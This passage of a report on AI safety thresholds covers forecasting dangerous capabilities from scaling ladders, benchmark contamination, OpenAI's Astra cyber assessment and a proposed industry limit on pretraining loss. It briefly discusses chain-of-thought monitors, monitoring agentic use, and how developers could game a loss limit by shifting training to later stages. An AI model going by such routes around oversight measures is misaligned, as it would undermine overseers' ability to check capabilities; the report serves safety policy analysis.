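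In the first case, the developer prepares safeguards that the model does not need. Measuring the score afterwards doesn't reveal the mistake, because 69.5% is also above the threshold. In the second case, the measurement does reveal the mistake, but only after the developer has paid for the preparations.

In the third case, the developer doesn't learn that its model is dangerous until it tests the finished model. If the required safeguard is protection against theft, the model may already have spent days or weeks on servers without it.

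The last case comes out right by accident, because the leak raises the forecast enough to make up for the missing subject data. If the developer removed the leaked questions but still ignored the subject material, its forecast would fall to 59.9% and it would make no preparations. The developer should still clean the ladder, but it also has to allow for changes in the training mixture.

The clean trend reaches 65% at about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, while the line fitted to the contaminated ladder reaches it at about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The leak therefore makes the threshold seem to need less than a sixth of the compute it really takes.

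### Why the two errors have different costs

A developer that prepares too early loses money and time. It may also refuse legitimate requests or limit what its own researchers can do with the model. The developer can reverse most of this by running better tests and lifting the restrictions.

Failing to notice that a model has crossed a threshold may cause irreversible harm. A developer can't recall a stolen model or undo an attack carried out with the model's help. Vaccaro and colleagues likewise consider an overlooked danger worse than a false alarm in uplift experiments.

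False alarms can still do harm, especially at the highest thresholds. OpenAI's 2025 framework calls for halting further development of a model at the Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic also argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. This is a serious argument against a unilateral pause, but a much weaker one against securing a model or limiting access to it while work continues.

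### Deriving a margin

These costs determine how large the margin should be. Let a be the cost of unneeded safeguards and b the cost of a missed crossing. If p is the target's clean score and T the threshold, preparing safeguards has the lower expected cost when

P(p ≥ T)·b ≥ P(p < T)·a

which is the same as

P(p ≥ T) ≥ a / (a + b)

If missing a crossing is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should add safeguards once the probability of crossing the threshold reaches 5%. This assumes that the safeguards work, and that a developer whose model needs them would eventually have to pay for them anyway.

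If forecasting errors follow a normal distribution around the forecast F, with a standard error of s, the rule becomes

F + z·s ≥ T

Here z is the number of standard errors that a normally distributed error exceeds with probability a / (a + b), and z·s is the upper error. The developer acts when the forecast plus its upper error reaches the threshold, even if the forecast alone is well below it.

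In the example, the forecast from the uncopied questions is 59.9%, with a standard error of about 5 points, so the probability that the clean score is at least 65% is about 15%.

| Cost of a missed crossing, relative to a false alarm | Act when the probability reaches | z | Forecast plus upper error | Decision at T = 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 0 | 59.9% | Wait |
| 4 times | 20% | 0.84 | 64.1% | Wait |
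| 19 times | 5% | 1.64 | 68.1% | Prepare safeguards |

The decision changes when a missed crossing is about 5.5 times as harmful as a false alarm. Nobody can measure that ratio precisely, but people who disagree about the decision can find out whether they disagree about the forecast or about how harmful each error is.

The 5 points cover only random variation in the ladder's scores, so the developer has to widen the range as described earlier. Allowing for subject data raises the top of the range to 73%. The target with the late material scores 76.9%, above this range, but the developer would still have been ready for it because the top of the range only has to reach the threshold, not the target's actual score.

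Past forecasts can help set the upper error. If a developer has made n forecasts in the same way, and the next error is no more likely to be large than the earlier ones, the next forecast has a 1 in n + 1 chance of underestimating the score by more than any earlier forecast did. It takes 19 past forecasts to bring that chance down to 5%. Few developers have trained that many large models with comparable recipes. Forecasts made with an unchanged data mixture are also a poor guide to the error when the mixture changes.

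On the example's clean trend, Anthropic's former sixfold compute buffer corresponds to a margin of about 11 points, because a model with one sixth of the compute needed to reach 65% would score about 54%. The margin would be smaller on a test where scores rise more slowly with compute.

If the error margin is wide enough, the forecast no longer affects the decision. With an upper error of 30 points on a test and a threshold of 65%, a developer would have to act on any forecast of 35% or more. It would do better to build the safeguards regardless of the forecast, or to find a test it can forecast more accurately.

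### OpenAI's assessment of Astra

OpenAI applied a rule of this kind, in words, to a real model in August 2026. On 7 August, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out the Critical cyber level for Astra, an upcoming model. A model reaches that level if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems without human intervention.
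- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI based its conclusion on expert assessments and on internal evaluations of Astra over the preceding few days, which indicated significant advances in coding and cybersecurity. It published no scores and did not mention smaller models or overlap between the test and training data. The announcement is therefore an example of testing a model during development, and we have no basis for treating it as a forecast from a scaling ladder.

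Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that OpenAI had not classified the model as Critical at that point. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, the company designated GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical cyber level.

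OpenAI began to act more than three weeks before that designation. It tightened security, monitored all agentic uses of Astra for risky actions, and paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet the stricter controls. A developer should act this way if it places the burden of proof on showing that a model is safe. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the company would similarly treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it could not show that the model was far enough below it.

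The timing was less reassuring, because OpenAI had already started some of the work without the stricter controls and had to pause it. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it was still rewriting it in August. An earlier warning could have given it more time. OpenAI didn't disclose in its August announcement whether it had forecast Astra's abilities before training, so we can't tell from this case whether a forecast would have provided that warning.

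### When memorised material is the hazard

Treating inflation as an error to remove, as this report has so far, can be a mistake when the training data contains dangerous material. An attacker would be using the model trained on that material, while the clean score describes a model that never saw it.

Suppose a biology benchmark includes a question about how to fix a laboratory procedure that keeps failing. The training data contains the question with its answer, "C", and also the manual the author based the question on. Memorising the letter doesn't enable a model to help anyone in a laboratory, but learning the manual may, even if a duplicate search marks the question as contaminated.

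A developer can start by asking the question without the answer options, and then changing the fault so that a different fix is needed:

- If the model fails without the options, it probably learned only the letter, and the developer can reasonably discount the original answer.
- If it gives the right fix but fails when the fault changes, it has memorised a passage. That could still be dangerous if the passage is hard to find elsewhere.
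- If it also solves the changed problem, it has a usable skill, and the developer shouldn't discount the answer because of where the skill came from.

The developer should run these tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses, as OpenAI does in its capability evaluations, because a refusal can look like ignorance. Even then, a failure isn't conclusive, because someone who steals the model can train it further. Kocyigit and Yildirim found that further training can restore the advantage a model got from leaked questions, even when that advantage seemed to have faded.

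For memorised passages, an uplift experiment is the most direct test. If the model only repeats what people can easily find, the uplift ratio should be close to 1. OpenAI's High threshold for biology similarly compares a novice with the model to one with the tools available in 2021. The experiment measures the danger without anyone having to decide whether the model's knowledge counts as contamination, but it needs many participants to detect a moderate effect.

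Until such results are available, the developer should compare the full measured score with the threshold. This applies even where only the clean score matters, because the measured score is the upper limit on the clean score derived earlier. This policy will cause some false alarms, but adjusting the score for overlap would give developers an easy way to avoid costly safeguards, since they can find some overlap for almost any public benchmark.

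Finding software flaws that nobody knew about tests a model on problems whose answers it cannot have memorised. In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work, to selected customers and rated it Critical. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, the company reported that its researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, all of which the browser's maker, Mozilla, classified as high severity. The model also helped develop working attacks on 948 flaws in Linux, of which 588 were previously unknown. It could have read about only the other 360 in its training data. These results are strong evidence of real skill, but the figures are OpenAI's own and its researchers worked with the model, so they do not show how much of the work it could have done without human help.

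## Setting limits on loss instead of benchmark scores

Developers could set a threshold on loss instead of a test score, since small models predict loss more reliably. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed this on 22 November 2026 in OpenAI's post *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He wants developers to agree on common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not to cross them until they reach a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

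Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so log-perplexity is the loss. OpenAI measured it for base models, before post-training, on code from its own codebase held out of training. The table adds the typical probability of the next token, assuming OpenAI used natural logarithms.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability | Ability that Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
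| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive chain-of-thought reasoning |
| A later model | about 0.76 | 47% | Solving open mathematics problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Further abilities, not yet known |

The future models may arrive soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's published losses. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months at the faster rate, but in more than two and a half years at the slower one.

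### Why limit loss

A developer can fit a scaling law to its ladder and estimate, before paying for a large run, how much compute would bring the target down to the limit. The estimate has to be precise because Pachocki's window is only 0.02 wide. Delphi's loss forecasts were off by 0.018 on average, which is almost the width of that window. But Delphi's losses were three or four times as high as OpenAI's, and an error of the same relative size at a loss of 0.70 would be about 0.005.

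Loss also stays informative for longer than most benchmarks. OpenAI points out in its post that giving GPT-2 or GPT-3 most modern tests would make little sense, and that models had largely saturated the older tests by the time of GPT-4.

A limit on training compute would be simpler to check, but it wouldn't account for better training methods. If a developer finds a way to train the same model with a tenth of the compute, a compute limit allows it to reach a much lower loss than before, while a loss limit stops it at the same loss. Pachocki expects that AI systems could produce a rapid series of such discoveries as soon as 2027. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) quotes a METR employee who prefers perplexity to compute for this reason, though he isn't sure it is exactly the right measure.

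### Which abilities appear at which loss

Pachocki concedes that nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. He doesn't know which ones will appear between a loss of 0.68 and 0.70, and says OpenAI may not be testing for them today. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, made the same point in a reply that thezvi quotes.

The proposal keeps the first step of the two-step forecasts described earlier, from compute to loss, and omits the second, from loss to ability. This avoids the less reliable calculation, but a safety team needs to know the model's abilities. A limit at 0.70 would be a precaution against unknown abilities, and there is little evidence for choosing 0.70 over, say, 0.73.

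The past record is weak evidence of how much lower loss improves performance, since it comes from a few models at one company whose methods were all improving at the same time. thezvi accepts that OpenAI's models became much better at mathematics when their loss fell, but questions how much of the gain the lower loss caused.

OpenAI's figures include a case where loss missed a large change in ability. According to thezvi, the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although they were almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning models. Under a limit on loss, the two models would have counted as roughly equal.

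Pachocki also acknowledges the problem that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its loss. He answers that pre-training creates the abilities that later stages draw out, and that the limits should also use other measurements. These would have to include tests of the finished model, so developers would still need benchmark thresholds and face the problems caused by training data overlapping the test.

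### How overlap lowers the loss

Even when code is held out of training, a model may have seen similar code. Programmers copy functions between projects, start from the same templates and use the same libraries. If a company holds out random files, the rest of each project can still be in the training data. Holding out whole projects is stricter, but those projects can share templates with projects in the training data.

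The effect on the measured loss is a weighted average:

L = (1 − f)·L_new + f·L_copy

Here f is the share of held-out tokens that lie in passages the model has memorised from near-copies, L_new is the model's loss on the other tokens, and L_copy is its loss on the memorised ones. If L_new is 0.76, L_copy is 0.05 and 3% of the tokens lie in memorised passages, the measured loss is 0.74. The reduction from 0.76 is as large as the width of Pachocki's window.

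Overlap would have little effect on the trend if f and L_copy stayed the same from model to model, but larger models memorise more from the same number of copies, and f can change over time. Hindustan Times describes the held-out data as a fixed snapshot of company code. Using the same snapshot for every model makes comparisons easier, but newer models may have trained on more public code that uses the same libraries. If OpenAI also trains on its own code, those models may have seen later versions of the same files.

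A developer can check for this by searching its training data for near-copies of the held-out files and plotting the loss separately for files with and without a match. If the loss falls equally fast on both, memorised passages probably don't explain the trend. The check needs enough unmatched code, and thezvi notes that OpenAI admits its held-out set is small. Much of the random noise cancels when every model predicts the same files, but results on a small set may still depend heavily on a few projects or libraries.

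Training on more code also lowers the loss on code, even if the training data contains no copies of the test code. Pachocki grants that loss on code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what they were trained on. Newer models could have the same problem to a lesser degree if OpenAI has changed the share of code in its training data. He chose the internal codebase because OpenAI relies on it most to track pre-training, and he suggests using general text to compare old and new models.

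Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) object to relying on any single collection of text, because a model's loss on one kind of text may not predict its loss on another. Their benchmark, *Paloma*, therefore measures loss separately in many domains. A common limit could also cover several domains, so that adding code to the training data would not move the whole measure.

A simple word count can show whether a new training mixture has moved closer to the test text. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) uses word-level unigram cross-entropy, which can be written as:

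H = −Σ b(w)·log t(w)

For each word w, b(w) is its share of the words in the test and t(w) is its share in the training data. H is lower when the words common in the test are also common in the training data. In the paper's pre-training experiments, datasets with a lower H tended to give higher benchmark scores. A developer could calculate H for its held-out code and publish it beside each loss. If the loss fell while H stayed the same, it would be less likely that the loss fell because the training data had shifted towards the held-out code's vocabulary.

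A limit on loss would also give developers a reason to make their base models look worse, whereas overlap with a benchmark normally helps them sell a model by making it look better. A developer could leave most code out of pre-training to stay within the limit, then add the code in a later stage. Pachocki notes that new methods can make training stages hard to separate, so an agreement would have to state exactly when to measure the loss and what training may follow.

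### Comparing laboratories

Two developers' losses are not comparable if their models use different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. A tokenizer that cuts text into longer pieces gives the model fewer tokens to predict, but each one is harder. Dividing the total by the number of bytes removes this difference:

bits per byte = L·T / (B·ln 2)

L is the loss per token, T is the number of tokens in the text, and B is its length in bytes. The factor ln 2 converts natural logarithms into bits. Suppose two invented models predict the same million bytes of code:

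| Model | Tokens | Loss per token | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 250,000 | 0.82 | 0.296 |
| B | 300,000 | 0.75 | 0.325 |

Model B has the lower loss per token, but A predicts the code better overall.

Taylor and McCoy, in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, propose another way to correct for differences between tokenizers. After the correction, Llama Scout did substantially worse than models that use far fewer parameters per token. Size is therefore a poor substitute for measuring how well a model predicts text.

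Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, reported that MAI-2 Base had a loss of 0.819 on OpenAI's evaluation set, which Microsoft used with permission. He places the model close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. MAI-2 Base uses the same tokenizer as OpenAI's model, so Microsoft could compare their losses without converting them. In the statement, which thezvi reproduces, Suleyman adds that comparisons between other laboratories might need bits per byte and will need different test data.

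Even this comparison may not be entirely fair, because OpenAI's training data may contain more code in the style of its own codebase than Microsoft's data does. If so, the 0.819 could underestimate MAI-2 Base's general ability. Neither sharing a tokenizer nor measuring loss in bits per byte corrects for this.

New text from a third party would be fairer if none of the laboratories had trained on anything close to it. The third party could keep the text secret and run the models itself. If it sent the text to every laboratory, the text could end up in the next models' training data.

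### Whether the acceleration is real

Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI and compute, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is a measurement artefact. thezvi doubts this but considers it possible, and is also concerned that the published losses may not correct for a change of tokenizer. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used cl100k, and OpenAI switched to o200k with GPT-4o.

If they don't, the error probably makes the earlier years look too flat. Suppose the new tokenizer cuts the same code into 3% fewer tokens. A model that predicts the code as well as GPT-4 would then have a loss of 0.94 instead of 0.91, which would hide real progress of that size. After correcting for this, the decline since February 2026 would be roughly five times as steep as the earlier decline, instead of seven times. The switch came well before 2026, so it can't explain the recent fall by itself.

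Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that METR investigated Anthropic and estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors.) That makes a real acceleration at OpenAI more plausible, but it doesn't test OpenAI's loss figures.

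### The unknown floor

Nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach on OpenAI's code. Pachocki expects progress to look slower near that floor, while each small reduction brings a larger gain in intelligence. The same fall in loss could therefore reflect very different gains in intelligence.

The scaling law from the beginning of the report, L(C) = E + A·C^(−α), shows how much the floor matters. Take an exponent α of 0.15, as in the earlier example, and a model with a loss of 0.76:

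- If the floor E is 0.50, a fall to 0.70 shrinks the gap to the floor from 0.26 to 0.20. That takes about 6 times the compute.
- If E is 0.65, the gap shrinks from 0.11 to 0.05, which takes about 190 times the compute.

These calculations assume the training method stays the same. A ladder's estimate of E can be badly wrong, especially if copied text has lowered the losses.

Overlap makes the limit seem closer as well. Suppose E is 0.50, the ladder is clean, and the larger model memorises enough near-copies to lower its measured loss by 0.02. It then reaches a measured 0.70 when its loss on new code is still 0.72. This takes about 3 times the compute instead of 6, so the developer stops earlier than the agreement intended. This error is less harmful for safety than the opposite one, which a developer causes by moving important training to a later stage.

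### When lower loss does not mean greater accuracy

In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) show that choosing the model with the lower loss can mean choosing the less accurate one. They start with the simple task of copying a string of zeros and ones. They prove that if a common type of language model confidently copies the first part of an endless string, however long that part is, there are other strings that it copies wrongly with almost the same loss.

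The proof relies on the fact that changing one digit in a very long string barely affects the model's predictions. The model therefore writes out the original string and gets the changed digit wrong. Because loss is an average, this mistake hardly raises it. If a model gives the right digit a probability of 0.1% at one position in a thousand and is almost certain of the other 999, its loss is only about 0.007. A similar mistake in a long program could stop the program from working.

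Confidence can also distort the comparison. For a model that chooses between two answers with the same confidence every time, the loss is:

L = −a·log(1 − γ) − (1 − a)·log γ

Here a is the model's accuracy and 1 − γ is the probability it gives to its chosen answer. A model that is right 70% of the time with 60% confidence has a loss of 0.63. One that is right 80% of the time with 97% confidence has a loss of 0.73, because its mistakes, though rarer, each add much more to the loss. Selecting by loss would favour the first model, although the second is more accurate.

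Veličković and colleagues tested how often this happens in practice by training a small model to tell whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. They saved the model every 100 steps and tested each version. On strings of up to 16 digits, the lengths used in training, lower loss went with higher accuracy (a correlation of −0.94). On strings of 128 digits, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate version had one of the worst losses.

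The paper dates from February 2026, so it isn't a reply to Pachocki. Its experiments use much simpler tasks than predicting a company's code. They give no reason to expect that loss usually ranks large models wrongly, and they support using it on familiar data. But loss could be a much weaker guide to the abilities that most concern a safety team, such as finding new kinds of attack, because these may be very different from anything in the held-out code.

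### What other developers have agreed to

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supports common limits and connects them to the White House accord, in which laboratories agreed to establish safety standards. PYMNTS notes that Pachocki set no first limit or date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal also does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

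Microsoft has gone furthest in response. It published its 0.819 and committed to sharing its pre-training progress on a common test set. Suleyman's statement supports transparency but does not commit Microsoft to stopping at any particular loss.

Anthropic had not published comparable figures by 30 November. It has said it prefers evaluations of capabilities, but according to thezvi it has not named a specific alternative measure. He suggests securities law may be one reason for its silence, because Anthropic had recently sold shares to the public and was in a quiet period until 14 December.
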